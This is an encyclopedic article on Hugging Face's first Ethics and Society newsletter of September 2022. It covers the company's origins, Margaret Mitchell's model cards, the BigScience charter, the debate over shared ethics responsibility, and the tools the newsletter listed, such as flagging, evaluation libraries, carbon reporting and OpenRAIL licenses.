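# The First Hugging Face Ethics and Society Newsletter (September 2022)

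## Hugging Face and its ethics work before September 2022

The Ethics and Society Newsletter is a series of posts on the ethics of machine learning by employees of Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing machine learning models. A machine learning model is a program that learns its behavior from data instead of following hand-written rules. The first issue came out on 22 September 2022 and is about 900 words long. Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist at the company, signed it "Meg, on behalf of the Ethics and Society regulars". The regulars were an open group of staff from across the company. They declined to list values for all of Hugging Face and pointed to tools and policies instead. Much of that approach comes from two earlier efforts, Mitchell's work on documenting models and BigScience, an open research project that built a multilingual language model in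 2021 and 2022.

### From chatbot to model host

Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf founded Hugging Face in New York in 2016 and named it after an emoji. Their product was a chatbot app for teenagers. Delangue, the chief executive, announced it on Product Hunt, a site for launching new products, as an AI meant to be "fun and emotional" rather than useful or accurate. By then, a few thousand teenagers had exchanged more than a million messages with it, and over 30% of users had expressed some emotional attachment to it. VentureBeat compared the app to a pet or a Tamagotchi. The company was still promoting the same idea in July 2018, when PR Newswire's *Hugging Face's artificial intelligence wants to become your artificial BFF* (2018), a press release, reported traffic of over a million messages a day.

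Hugging Face turned to open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change, soon afterwards. According to *Partnering with Hugging Face*, a post by Sequoia, one of its investors, the company was the first to rebuild BERT, an influential language model from Google, in the popular programming library PyTorch and share the result. By December 2019 it was raising $15 million to build a software library for processing human language, so the change of business came at some point in the seventeen months after that press release. *Ethics and Society Newsletter #1* (2022) begins by describing the firm as "originating as an open-source company" with collaboration, responsibility and transparency among its founding values, which fits the company of 2019 better than that of 2016.

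By 2022 the center of the business was the Hub, the website where users publish and download models, datasets and demos. Each has a repository, which consists of its page and files. A repository that runs a demo or small application in the browser is called a Space, and it lets visitors try a model without installing anything. A model usually comes with a model card, a document on its intended uses, limits, training data and test results. Delangue told VentureBeat in May 2022 that "GitHub of machine learning" was an accurate description, referring to the site where programmers share code. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all used the Hub. Because outsiders made so much of what the Hub holds, ethics at Hugging Face involved deciding what to ask of the people who upload, as well as how its own staff should build things.

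The company was growing very fast. On 9 May 2022 it announced a $100 million funding round led by the investment firm Lux Capital, at a reported valuation of $2 billion (SiliconANGLE, *AI startup Hugging Face raises $100M in funding at $2B valuation*, 2022). Its reported revenue for 2021 was under $10 million, which came from paid products for organizations, including a version of the Hub for internal projects, a service that automates training, and hosting for models in use. According to the announcement, quoted in Changelog's *Hugging Face raised $100 million for open/collaborative machine learning*, the Hub had 100,000 models and 10,000 datasets. Sequoia counted 50,000 *public* models, so the larger figure may include private ones.

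Built In's *Hugging Face Pulls in $100M Series C to Hire, Develop Product* reports that the staff grew from 30 to over 120 in about a year, since the previous funding round. At least three quarters of the employees were therefore recent arrivals when the regulars asked the whole company to share responsibility for ethics.

### Margaret Mitchell and model cards

Mitchell trained in linguistics and computer science and worked at Microsoft Research on Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind users. She told Britney Muller in Hugging Face's interview series *Machine Learning Experts* that this work turned her towards ethics. The image-description systems she worked on would call white people "people" and Black people "black people". She also gave one system a series of photographs of a huge explosion, taken from close by, and it called the view beautiful. The model had learned that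 color in the sky is good because people mostly photograph it in sunsets and fireworks.

Mitchell then moved to Google, where she founded the Ethical AI team and co-led it with Timnit Gebru. Gebru, who had worked in hardware engineering at Apple, had noticed that electronic components come with specification sheets but datasets don't, so she proposed "datasheets for datasets". Mitchell reasoned that engineers care about launches, so they would write such a document if it counted as part of the launch. While at Google, she, Gebru and seven co-authors set out a version for models, the model card, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018).

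*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists the nine sections of the original model card. The first two cover basic facts about the model and the uses its developers intended. The third covers "factors", which are things that may change how well the model works, such as the group a person belongs to, and the fourth covers the measures of performance. The next two describe the data used for testing and for training. The seventh, "quantitative analyses", gives results for each group separately, because a good average can hide bad results for some people. The last two cover ethical questions and any remaining warnings and advice.

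Mitchell's example of why this matters is face analysis. Researchers found that Amazon's system misjudged gender disproportionately often for Black women, and Amazon replied that the researchers had used the wrong decision threshold, which is the score (0.7, say) above which a classifier's output counts as a yes. Someone then asked a police agency that used such a system what threshold it had set, and the agency said it was not using one. A card that states the threshold and the errors to expect at each setting would at least have given the buyer this information, though the buyer might not have read it. Mitchell also acknowledged that the people who have to fill in cards are often developers who want to ship a model and would rather not stop to think about documentation. She told Muller that Hugging Face appealed to her partly because it gave her the chance to standardize the process there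 and automate as much of it as possible.

Google fired Gebru in December 2020 and Mitchell in February 2021, after disagreements over a paper they had co-written on the dangers of large language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. Google disputes that account and said Mitchell had moved thousands of files to outside accounts. She had reportedly been searching her work email for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Mitchell supported herself by consulting for some months, then joined Hugging Face in August 2021.

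That October she explained the choice in Tech Brew's *AI-ethics pioneer Margaret Mitchell on her five-year plan*. She said she had become good at "retrofitting" ethical processes onto companies built without them, but had found it very hard and now wanted a company with ethical values at its core from the start. Hugging Face then had 60 employees. Within a year, she wanted documentation for models and datasets to be the norm, so that leaving it out would look strange. She thought this was within reach because Facebook, Nvidia, OpenAI and others had begun to use model cards or something like them.

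For her much harder five-year goal, Mitchell wanted people to be able to contest how models and datasets represent them. People whose writing ended up in a training set had no way to refuse, and she named two research problems that stood in the way: finding the data a person objects to, and removing its influence from a model already trained on it. She also hoped that ownership of data would shift from whoever finds it to whoever creates it. The one-year goal was due a month after the first newsletter, and the five-year goal in October 2026.

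By May 2022 she was chief ethics scientist, according to TWIML AI's *Data Rights, Quantification and Governance for Ethical AI with Margaret Mitchell* (2022). She told Muller that her work included writing tools for engineers, developing statistical tests for datasets, studying how the Universal Declaration of Human Rights might apply to AI, and making hiring more inclusive. She also worked on data governance for BigScience.

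### BigScience and its charter

BigScience grew out of conversations in late 2020 and early 2021 between Wolf, of Hugging Face, and GENCI and IDRIS, the French public bodies responsible for the Jean Zay supercomputer. According to Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) in *BigScience*, the organizers objected that private companies trained nearly all large language models, without oversight from other researchers or from the people most likely to suffer from the results. The project began in January 2021 with a request for computing time that named openness, inclusion and responsibility as its values. Over 1,200 people eventually registered, of whom 365, living in 38 countries, left a traceable contribution to the released work.

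The project's ten proposed working groups grew to thirty. Some worked on the model's design, engineering, evaluation and data, while others worked in parallel on data governance and "ethical and legal scholarship". Participants could belong to several groups at once. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Ilić and colleagues, 2022) explains how the project divided this work among ethics, law and governance. It defines ethics as concerning what people ought to do and as binding only those who accept it, while law carries sanctions. Governance is the set of procedures that puts both into practice. The project applied all three to its own running, to the data and to the release of the model. The data work produced a structure for international governance, a model agreement between data owners and hosts, and a catalog of sources that speakers and experts of each language helped to assemble. The model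 was released with a detailed model card and a license that forbids certain harmful uses, an early example of what became OpenRAIL.

The legal group collected questions from all the other groups. In January 2022 it put these questions to law graduates at New York University in a week-long hackathon covering nine jurisdictions, including Brazil, China, Japan and South Africa. The graduates produced a playbook for researchers on questions such as whether copyrighted text can legally be used for training in research, and what privacy law requires for text from the web.

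BigScience wrote its ethical charter to let contributors commit to shared values, to serve as the basis for more specific documents such as the license, and to promote those values among other researchers. The charter names inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility as intrinsic values, meaning they are worth having for their own sake. It also lists extrinsic values, which are means to the intrinsic ones. Working across disciplines, for instance, is a means to inclusivity, and making the model multilingual from the outset is a means to diversity. The project could therefore replace a means that stopped working without reopening the debate about its intrinsic values.

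Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis (2022) explain the reasoning behind the form in *Social Context of LLMs*, the second post of the same series. They judged utilitarianism, virtue ethics and the ethics of duty a poor fit because each works towards one unified definition of value, which the participants did not share. They instead adopted the Confucian idea of harmony, in which differing values coexist and people work out a balance between them in context. The group therefore made decisions by consensus without requiring unanimity, and continued each discussion until it had dealt with every major objection. In a few cases it did not manage this, and the participants asked a core organizer to decide.

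Drafting took months. It began with a shared document open to everyone's suggestions and continued through meetings every two weeks, with written comments in between. Akiki and colleagues report that the definitions provoked strong feelings and that it was hard to get people to take part. More people joined in once there was a first draft to respond to. Specialists in applied ethics and law made the final revision. Participants adopted the text through a questionnaire, which allowed less nuance than the debates but reached people who had no time for them.

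The charter's influence on the work is difficult to judge. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the finished model, presents the charter and the legal research as guides to choices throughout the project, but that is the project's own account. Akiki and colleagues write that rules for governing data should be set before anyone looks for sources, and that sources should be found before processing begins. Because the dates for the supercomputer were fixed, the groups had to do much of this in parallel, "with more or less success". Most contributors were also unpaid, and when decisions stalled before a deadline, Hugging Face often contributed staff time to resolve them. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have accomplished what it did without this help.

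BigScience's closing workshop took place on 27 May 2022, and BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), came out in early July. BigScience gave the regulars a worked example of a project that agreed on its own values near the start and kept them open to revision.

### The colleagues, and who counted as a regular

Yacine Jernite earned a PhD from New York University in 2018 and worked as a researcher at Facebook's AI laboratory until 2020, according to the biography in the ACLU's *News & Commentary written by Yacine Jernite*. Jernite then joined Hugging Face (the biography gives no exact date) and coordinated data work and multidisciplinary research within BigScience.

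By June 2022, Sasha Luccioni was a research scientist at Hugging Face, studying the environmental and social effects of AI. That month, she and her co-authors published the overview of BigScience's ethical and legal work. Her co-authors' note about her does not include her start date.

According to her Polytechnique Insights profile, the philosopher Giada Pistilli coordinated the drafting of the charter and helped with the BigScience license. She joined Hugging Face on 9 May 2022, the day of the funding announcement, probably after much of the drafting was done. VentureBeat reported that day that she had a PhD, but she was still working on one at the Sorbonne.

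Irene Solaiman became head of global policy at Hugging Face in April 2022. She had earlier worked at OpenAI on GPT-2 and GPT-3, two predecessors of ChatGPT. There she tested language models for social bias and tried them out in Bengali.

These four were probably Ethics and Society regulars along with Mitchell, since all four were at Hugging Face by September 2022 and worked on subjects the first issue covers. But Mitchell is the only one the issue places in the group. It names only "Meg" and describes the members as an open group of people from across the company who meet as equals. Hugging Face later published a page for its ethics and society work, which doesn't list members either. Jernite and Pistilli belonged to the company's Machine Learning and Society team, a research group, but that team's staff can't be treated as a list of the regulars. In Hugging Face's *Machine Learning and Society*,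 the team describes itself as contributing to wider ethics discussions across the company, which implies that those discussions included other people.

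## What the first issue said

Mitchell and the other regular contributors open Hugging Face's first Ethics and Society newsletter with history. They explain the company's three founding values (collaboration, responsibility and transparency) through the way open-source programmers work. Anyone can see the code and the choices in it, the author's account name stays attached to it, and other people can criticize it or add to it.

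The regulars credit the next values to the company's users. Researchers who put their models and data on the Hub introduced reproducibility (other people can repeat a result). As the Hub grew, employees added documentation requirements and free courses. The regulars connect these with auditability (outsiders can inspect how a system was made) and with understanding the math, code, processes and people behind it. On this account, a company's values keep developing from how people use its products, so a fixed list looks like a mistake.

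### The founding claim

The history fits badly with the earlier chatbot, which is hard to call transparent. Delangue told readers of Product Hunt that the team had spent six months building it "in secret". A reporter who tried the app for Vice's *Don't Send Your Selfies to This Creepy Chatbot for Teens* found that it kept demanding a selfie. The reporter asked how the makers would use the picture and what their privacy policy was, and each time got the same canned line about taking another photo. The policy, which the reporter later found, allowed the company to use people's information to choose which content and products to show them, and to pass non-identifying data to marketers. The reporter acknowledged that these terms were ordinary for an online service. Delangue explained that users had wanted to send selfies, because teenagers express emotion that way.

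The case for responsibility is stronger. A commenter on Product Hunt worried that depressed or awkward teenagers would talk to the app instead of to people. Delangue replied that the bot asked users whether they had seen friends that day and encouraged them to talk to people they liked, and that it therefore prepared them for company rather than replacing it. Delangue had at least thought about the risk, though he cited only the team's own experience as support.

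The best evidence for an early belief in openness comes from Betaworks, the company's first investor. Borthwick (2026), in *Hugging Face + Nvidia*, writes that the founders always cared about open systems, and recalls that Delangue used to live-tweet university classes and that the team shared its board updates as Google Docs. Borthwick was celebrating the company's sale and had every reason to tell a consistent story. Even by this account, the founders decided to build a platform for open-source AI, and published the original app's code, only after releasing their version of BERT. They may well have been in the habit of sharing things openly in 2016, but they were not yet developing their product that way.

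### Ethics "from the start"

The regulars also describe operationalizing ethics, or turning stated values into working practices, as an open research area. They write that scholars have discussed ethics and AI for decades, but that tested practices for developers began to appear only in the last ten years. They attribute this partly to models outgrowing their benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare them, and spreading into applications that affect everyday life. They don't fully explain the connection, but presumably they worry that a company can learn little from a high benchmark score about how a model's decisions will affect the people subject to them, and that no other accepted test existed.

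The regulars then present Hugging Face as an experiment in what a technology company looks like if it has ethics in mind from the start. Mitchell had given much the same reason for joining. The company was already six years old and in its second line of business, so "from the start" is not literally true. But the regulars also write of joining "just as it begins to grow", which is easier to defend.

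Hugging Face had a chief ethics scientist early by industry standards. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people who handled ethics at well-known technology companies, all with more than 1,000 employees and with headquarters or large offices in California. Many interviewees said that companies grow very large before they mature as organizations, and that by then discussion is about avoiding business risk. A company tends to take up ethics once it is confident it will survive. Hugging Face was far smaller than any of these companies and had little revenue when it had a chief ethics scientist.

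The experiment, though, had no stated definition of failure. The regulars write that they are still looking for criteria for "good" machine learning and want to harmonize individuals' values with those of the wider community. That wording recalls the idea of harmony behind the BigScience charter.

They committed to publishing the newsletter every season, at the equinox and the solstice. The first issue came out on the day of the September equinox, by New York time, so the next was due on 21 December. They also promised several other pieces "in the coming months" on values, the tensions between them and putting ethics into practice.

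### A group that was not a team

The regulars considered it critical that they were "not a dedicated team". They argued that a company makes decisions involving values throughout its work, so everyone who takes part in that work has to learn about the ethical stakes and accept some responsibility for them. If a separate department did this, the rest of the staff could carry on as before.

The regulars seem to have been a standing discussion group with loosely defined membership. Irene Solaiman, Nima Boscarino, Giada Pistilli, Yacine Jernite and Elizabeth Allendorf signed Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, from 2023, "on behalf of" the regulars, which confirms that at least three of Mitchell's likely colleagues belonged by then. The suggested citation for that issue adds four more authors, including Mitchell. Hugging Face's public policy page also lists the regulars, along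 with the legal team and machine learning engineers, among the groups whose expertise its policy work draws on. Outsiders could join in through an ethics and society channel on the company's Discord chat server.

Hugging Face already had a team working in this area, called Machine Learning and Society. An anniversary post says the team turned three in June 2025, so it began three months before the newsletter (Hugging Face, 2025). It grew out of BigScience. As that project wound down, some of the employees involved wanted to keep researching the regulation, environmental effects and governance of AI close to the people building it. They thought the Hub made them unusually well placed to do this because they could see how very different communities make and use models. By October 2025 the team counted more than 60 research outputs. The ACLU lists Jernite as the team's head.

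Both accounts can be true because the regulars were describing themselves, not the whole company. Their group was a forum open to all staff. According to Hugging Face, the Machine Learning and Society team's job was research and public policy, and it also took part in the wider discussions. Jernite belonged to both groups. The team also set its founding date retrospectively, so in September 2022 it may have been little more than a few people from BigScience.

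Mitchell, for one, was employed to work on ethics full time, though someone who read only the first issue could easily conclude that nobody at Hugging Face was. The regulars could share the work across the company partly because it already paid specialists to do some of it.

### Who owns shared work

The obvious objection to making everyone responsible for this work is that nobody will do it, because every engineer with a deadline can assume that somebody else has checked the training data.

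Research on ethics staff gives this objection some support. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at companies with between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. They contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The interviewees said their colleagues mostly liked the idea of ethical AI but did not act on it. Product managers controlled time and money, and resisted anything that might delay a launch. Companies rewarded staff for revenue or user numbers, while the benefits of preventing harm were hard to measure. Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

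These workers had no authority of their own and depended on charm and diplomacy, so the same problem might get fixed in one team and ignored in another. They also took personal risks. One of them, called Dave in the study, had started the ethics work at a company and then left, expecting to have to act as a whistle-blower with no protection. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalized groups, who were also the most likely to feel obliged to speak up. An open group of volunteers has even less formal power. The regulars at Hugging Face named no one who would decide and claimed no right to stop anything, so a regular who objected to a release would have had to rely on colleagues' goodwill to be heard.

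One interview shows what can go wrong when each product team handles fairness on its own. A director at a large company told Ali and colleagues that there had never been any need to consult the company's fairness team, because every product team had its own standards and procedures. Academics had publicly criticized the director's part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

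Microsoft's ethics and society team soon became a real example of the objection. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that the team had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A separate Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules, and the team showed product designers how to apply them. In October 2022, the month after the Hugging Face newsletter, Microsoft cut the team to about seven. John Montgomery, a vice president, told the staff that the chief executive and the chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Montgomery said the team was not going away but "evolving", with more of the effort moving into individual product teams. Microsoft eliminated the rest of the team on 6 March 2023.

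Montgomery's defense is close to the regulars' argument, and the similarity shows how useful the idea of shared responsibility can be to a company that wants fewer objections. Microsoft said it had increased the number of people in product teams who were accountable for its principles. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, told Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, that when she visited some years earlier, the company really had spread ethical principles through its organization, but she doubted that this would last without the extra team at the center.

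However, the Microsoft team had not been very powerful while it existed. In 2022 it warned that an image generator could copy living artists almost perfectly from a prompt containing little more than a name, and it proposed blocking such names. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking the names, while Microsoft said it had made changes in response to the team's concerns. A company can overrule a dedicated team. It can also abolish one in a single meeting, because the team has a budget line and a list of members, whereas habits that have spread across a workforce are harder to get rid of.

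Ali and colleagues also found a good deal of evidence for sharing. Some product staff treated ethics as "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand all of it to the specialists, although only the product team knew the model well enough to fix it. Teams often asked for advice after they had trained a model, when changes were hard to make, and the interviewees had much better experiences when they were involved at the design stage. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of an ethics team at their company, though this is a tiny sample.

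These companies were all at least fifty times the size of Hugging Face in 2022. An engineer at Hugging Face could more easily have known Mitchell personally, so specialists there would probably have been less isolated than the findings suggest, and a shared duty would perhaps have been less likely to be neglected.

Having an owner and sharing the work can also overlap. Metcalf and colleagues point out that in corporate language, the "owner" of a project rarely does it alone, but makes sure other departments do their part. Mitchell was the closest Hugging Face had to such an owner. The interviewees in the later study mostly wanted something similar, with reviews early in a project and someone with the authority to require changes before launch. The regulars had a good way to raise ethical questions across a company, but had not yet described how to settle them when they conflicted with a deadline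 or a paying customer's demands.

### Values without a company-wide list

The regulars also chose to offer "no global list of values or principles". They argued that projects differ in context and foreseeable effects, so each should work out and publish its own values, with the help of public discussion. This decision is in tension with their opening, which names collaboration, transparency and responsibility as values for the whole company. They seem to have treated these three as a starting point and left each project to decide what they required and what else mattered.

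Hugging Face already had an example. In May 2022 its multimodal learning group, which worked on models that combine different kinds of data, such as images and text, published an ethical charter under the title Hugging Face's *Putting ethical principles at the core of the research lifecycle* (2022). The group's researchers and engineers discussed it with specialists in ethics, data governance and privacy, and adopted five values:

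- Be transparent about the project's aims, data sources, tools and decisions, so that outsiders can see its weak points.
- Share open and reproducible work, with precise descriptions of data and experiments, and give everyone access to the results for their intended uses.
- Be fair, which the group defined as treating all human beings equally. This meant reviewing both the data and the model's output for bias.
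- Be self-critical, for instance by looking for better ways to filter training data and by avoiding hype.
- Give credit through proper licenses and attribution.

The group also listed uses it wanted to prevent. Some were plainly malicious, such as harassment and disinformation. Others included generating personal information that identifies someone, breaking the law, and careless use in fields such as medicine, finance and immigration.

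Most of this is a statement of aims, and an outsider would struggle to show that the group had not been self-critical enough. Two of its promises were easier to check. The group promised to make any change in the same document, with a reason and a public history on GitHub, so it could not drop a value without the change being visible. It also promised to record, throughout the project, how it put the values into practice and what the drawbacks were, so anyone could later check whether that record existed.

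The charter is weakest where its values conflict. The group acknowledged that fairness can conflict with openness, and privacy with the sharing of datasets, and said it would weigh risks and benefits case by case, but it set no order of priority. It could therefore justify releasing a dataset containing personal details by appealing to openness, or withholding it by appealing to privacy. An outsider could demand the reasoning but could hardly show that either decision broke the charter.

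The five values may also not have needed a project of their own. None is specific to images and text, so a group working on speech could have adopted them unchanged. A comparison with BigScience gives the regulars' argument more support. Both charters include openness and reproducibility, but BigScience, a large multilingual project, made inclusivity and diversity central, while the multimodal group chose fairness and credit. The emphasis did change with the work, but Hugging Face could have written down the shared values once for everybody.

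A company-wide list of principles might not have made it much easier for outsiders to hold Hugging Face to account. Ali and colleagues cite scholars who consider such principles toothless and vague, and a word like "fairness" on a corporate website binds nobody in particular. A project charter at least has a date, a responsible group and a specific piece of work to compare it with. Outsiders could enforce either kind of document only by embarrassing the company.

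The main gap is in decisions that belong to no project. A charter for one research group doesn't cover which customers Hugging Face serves, what it charges for or who owns it. Hugging Face did set site-wide rules for its users, in a code of conduct and content guidelines, so it was willing to write general rules for other people's behavior while leaving its own values to individual projects. Ownership became a practical question in September 2026, when the chip company NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the platform would stay open to models from every developer and would not require NVIDIA hardware. These commitments cover the whole company and are specific enough for outsiders to check, but they came from its buyer.

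## The tools and policies the issue listed

The regulars listed tools and policies ranging from comment threads to a new kind of license. Most were optional, so developers could decide whether to measure a model's emissions or use a restrictive license. Only the Code of Conduct and the content guidelines applied to everyone on the Hub. Hugging Face described several of the measurement tools without naming them, so their names here are inferred from what the company had released by then.

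### Discussions, rules and the flag

In May 2022, Hugging Face added a Community tab to repositories on the Hub. Anyone with an account could open a public discussion there or propose a change to the files for the owner to accept or reject. Someone who found slurs in a dataset could therefore tell its owner and warn later visitors in one message, though the owner could ignore it.

The Code of Conduct covered how people treated each other in these discussions, and the content guidelines covered what they could put on the Hub. Hugging Face said that by 2023 it was monitoring the discussions for breaches of the Code, and that moderators could withdraw from hateful ones.

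The new threads had an early test in June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a large YouTube following, had further trained GPT-J, an openly available language model, on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism. He used the model to run bots on the same board, where they posted about 15,000 messages in a day without disclosing that they were bots. He then published the model on the Hub as GPT-4chan.

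Other researchers objected in the model's Community tab, where Delangue replied that the bot experiment was inappropriate. At first the company disabled only the box that let visitors try the model in the browser. It left downloads available because Delangue thought researchers could learn from comparing the model with others. Hugging Face soon blocked downloads too, but by then people had downloaded the model more than a thousand times, and the company had no way to recall those copies.

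Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, explain why such cases are hard to moderate. A model can contain objectionable material, as a video can, but it is also an open-ended tool. A troll could use GPT-4chan to produce abuse, and someone building an abuse filter could use it to produce test data. Moderators can't judge a model by opening its file, which is a very long list of numbers.

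Hugging Face added the flag three months later, and Giada Pistilli announced it on Twitter on 19 September, three days before the newsletter. The regulars gave no reason for the timing, so any link to GPT-4chan is a guess. The flag at first covered models and Spaces, and by 2023 it also covered datasets and discussions. A logged-in user chooses the report option and writes an explanation. Hugging Face's current help page, *Moderation*, lists four reasons for reporting: an ethical issue, a legal issue, "not working" and "other".

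A report on a repository opens a public thread in its Community tab, so the owner is usually the first person who can act on it. In its 2023 account, Hugging Face asks owners to make "reasonable efforts" to respond. If users flag a model as high risk, the company considers several measures:

- showing it less prominently in feeds and trending lists
- asking the owner to gate it, so that people must request access
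- asking the owner to make it private
- disabling access

Staff use the same threads. In one titled *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member, no-mad, told a Space's owner that the company had received several reports about what people were uploading there. The staff member asked the owner to add guardrails, suggested not storing every resulting picture, and wrote that the owner, as "the provider of the service", was responsible for keeping the Space within the law.

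Public reports work well for a complaint about a biased dataset, because other users can add evidence and see whether the owner answers. But a woman who finds a model made to produce nude pictures of her would have to describe it in front of its owner and everyone else, and her report would draw attention to the model. Hugging Face also accepts reports by email, and it handles reports about individual comments privately. A visitor can propose a "Not For All Audiences" tag, which puts a warning in front of violent or sexual material, but the owner has to accept the change.

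### Evaluation, data and carbon

The "library for evaluation" was almost certainly Evaluate, which Hugging Face released in spring 2022. Hugging Face lists a paper about it among its team's research. A developer can load a standard test with a line or two of code instead of writing a new version, which matters because small differences in the code can make two published scores impossible to compare. Evaluate has metrics, which score a model's answers against the correct ones, comparisons between two models, and measurements of datasets. The developer still decides what to test, and the library doesn't require separate results for each group, which a model card should include. In October 2022 the company added tests for toxic and biased text. Hugging Face now recommends a newer library, LightEval, for large language models.

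For data, the regulars mentioned code for finding "skews and biases" and experimental analysis tools that required no coding. Both descriptions fit the Data Measurements Tool, which Luccioni, Jernite and Mitchell had introduced in November 2021. It ran in the browser on a few popular text datasets and showed duplicates, missing entries, text lengths and which words tended to appear alongside terms for groups of people.

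It did this with a statistic called normalized pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 sentences, of which 100 contain "she" and 20 contain "nurse". If the words were unrelated, about two sentences would contain both. If ten do, the pair is five times as common as expected by chance. The statistic takes the logarithm of that ratio and rescales it to run from −1 (the words never occur together) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (they always occur together). In this example, it is about 0.35. A user could then compare this score with the one for "he" and "nurse". A large gap shows a skew in the text, but people still have to judge whether it would do harm in a particular application.

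The carbon tool was probably CodeCarbon, which Luccioni had helped create before joining the company. It estimates the electricity used in training and multiplies it by the local grid's emissions per kilowatt-hour. If a graphics processor (GPU) draws 300 watts for 100 hours, it uses 30 kilowatt-hours, which produces 12 kg of carbon dioxide on a grid that emits 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour. The model card records emissions in grams, so the developer would enter 12,000, not 12. The card also has fields for the source of the estimate, the hardware, the location and whether the figure covers a model's original training or later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). Location matters because the same job on a grid that emits 0.03 kg per kilowatt-hour produces only 0.9 kg.

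Even a correct entry can leave out much of a model's carbon footprint. In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM*, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2022) attributed 24.7 tonnes of emissions to the power used directly in training the model. The total rose to 50.5 tonnes when they included equipment manufacturing and the energy the computers used while idle.

Castaño, Martínez-Fernández, Franch and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models*, collected data on about 170,000 models from the Hub and found carbon emissions figures for only 1,417, under 1%. That share had stopped growing. The developers who report emissions may be unusually careful or have unusually small models, so their average is weak evidence about the Hub as a whole.

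Documentation in general did better. Liang, Rajani, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *What's Documented in AI?*, analyzed 32,111 model cards from the Hub in October 2022, days after the newsletter. Fewer than half of the roughly 75,000 models had a card, but those that did accounted for about 90% of downloads. About three quarters of the cards described training, while around 17% covered limitations, 15% evaluation and 2% environmental impact. Developers wrote little about what might go wrong, which Mitchell's model card was supposed to bring out.

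The same researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and weekly downloads then rose moderately. If the cards caused the rise, model owners have a selfish reason to document their work, which may persuade them more than an appeal to responsibility.

### The Private Hub and OpenRAIL

The Private Hub, which Hugging Face launched in August 2022 and later renamed the Enterprise Hub, let paying organizations use the Hub's tools privately. A hospital could develop a model on patient records without making either public. The regulars listed it under secure development, and privacy is a good reason to have it. But outsiders can't discuss or flag a repository they can't see, so the product lacks some of the transparency that the other listed tools and policies rely on.

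OpenRAIL was an attempt to control what people do with a model after downloading it. The license lets anyone use, change and share the model for free, but forbids certain uses. In the version released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, these included exploiting minors, defaming or harassing people, and giving medical advice. Anyone who shares the model must pass on the same restrictions.

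If a laboratory releases an image model under these terms and a start-up publishes a version fine-tuned on photographs of skin, the license treats the new model as a derivative. The start-up may charge for it and add its own terms, but it must repeat the original restrictions and give users a copy of the license. A clinic that downloads this model and uses it to diagnose patients breaks the ban on medical advice, even though it has never dealt with the laboratory.

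The laboratory could try to enforce the license against the clinic, and so could the start-up for its own contribution. Neither a misdiagnosed patient nor Hugging Face is a party to the license. The patient would normally have to rely on other law, such as medical negligence. Hugging Face could remove the start-up's repository under its own rules, but it couldn't stop the clinic from running files it already had. If the start-up had left out the restrictions, the clinic might never have known about them, and the laboratory's clearest complaint would be against the start-up. It is also unclear whether copyright protects a model's parameters. If it doesn't, the laboratory would have to show that the clinic had agreed to a contract.

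Developers don't always carry a model's license terms over to the models they build from it. RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) notes that some developers train models using Meta's Llama and then publish them under Apache, a permissive open-source license, although they can't grant rights they don't have. The analyst firm RedMonk scanned about 2.9 million models in May 2026 and found that almost 70% carried no license. Among the rest, Apache was the most common, with about two and a half times as many models as the MIT license, which is also permissive. The OpenRAIL family came third.

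McDuff, Korjakow, Cambo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, counted roughly 40,000 software and model repositories with use restrictions by the end of 2023. They also conducted interviews and compared the clauses. Jernite and Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, who worked on such licenses at Hugging Face, co-wrote the paper. The count shows that the licenses spread, but it probably overstates how many people deliberately chose one, because everyone who publishes a fine-tuned copy of Stable Diffusion has to keep its restrictions. It also doesn't measure whether anyone obeyed the restrictions.

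Many open-source developers object on principle to licenses that forbid certain uses. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, rejects licenses that restrict the fields in which software can be used, and the free software movement puts the freedom to run a program for any purpose first. Critics also complain that phrases such as "medical advice" are vague, that a company combining five models may have to reconcile five lists of forbidden uses, and that criminals will ignore the restrictions.

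Supporters reply that OpenRAIL is "open" in the sense that it gives free access and reuse, and that they don't claim it meets the open-source definition. They also argue that model makers have more reason to set limits than people who write ordinary programs, because a model can do things its makers never planned. These replies answer the dispute about the name fairly well, but the practical complaints are harder to answer. McDuff and colleagues accept part of them when they call for standard clauses to avoid confusing users. The restrictions probably have the most effect on companies with lawyers and a reputation to lose, which are worth influencing but aren't behind the worst abuses on the Hub.

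### Consent, deepfakes and the content policy

In June 2023 Hugging Face replaced the content guidelines in place when the newsletter came out with a fuller content policy. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) makes consent a core value, both in what users see and in how the Hub's content represents people. The company still preferred owners and users to resolve conflicts themselves and said it would step in "only when necessary".

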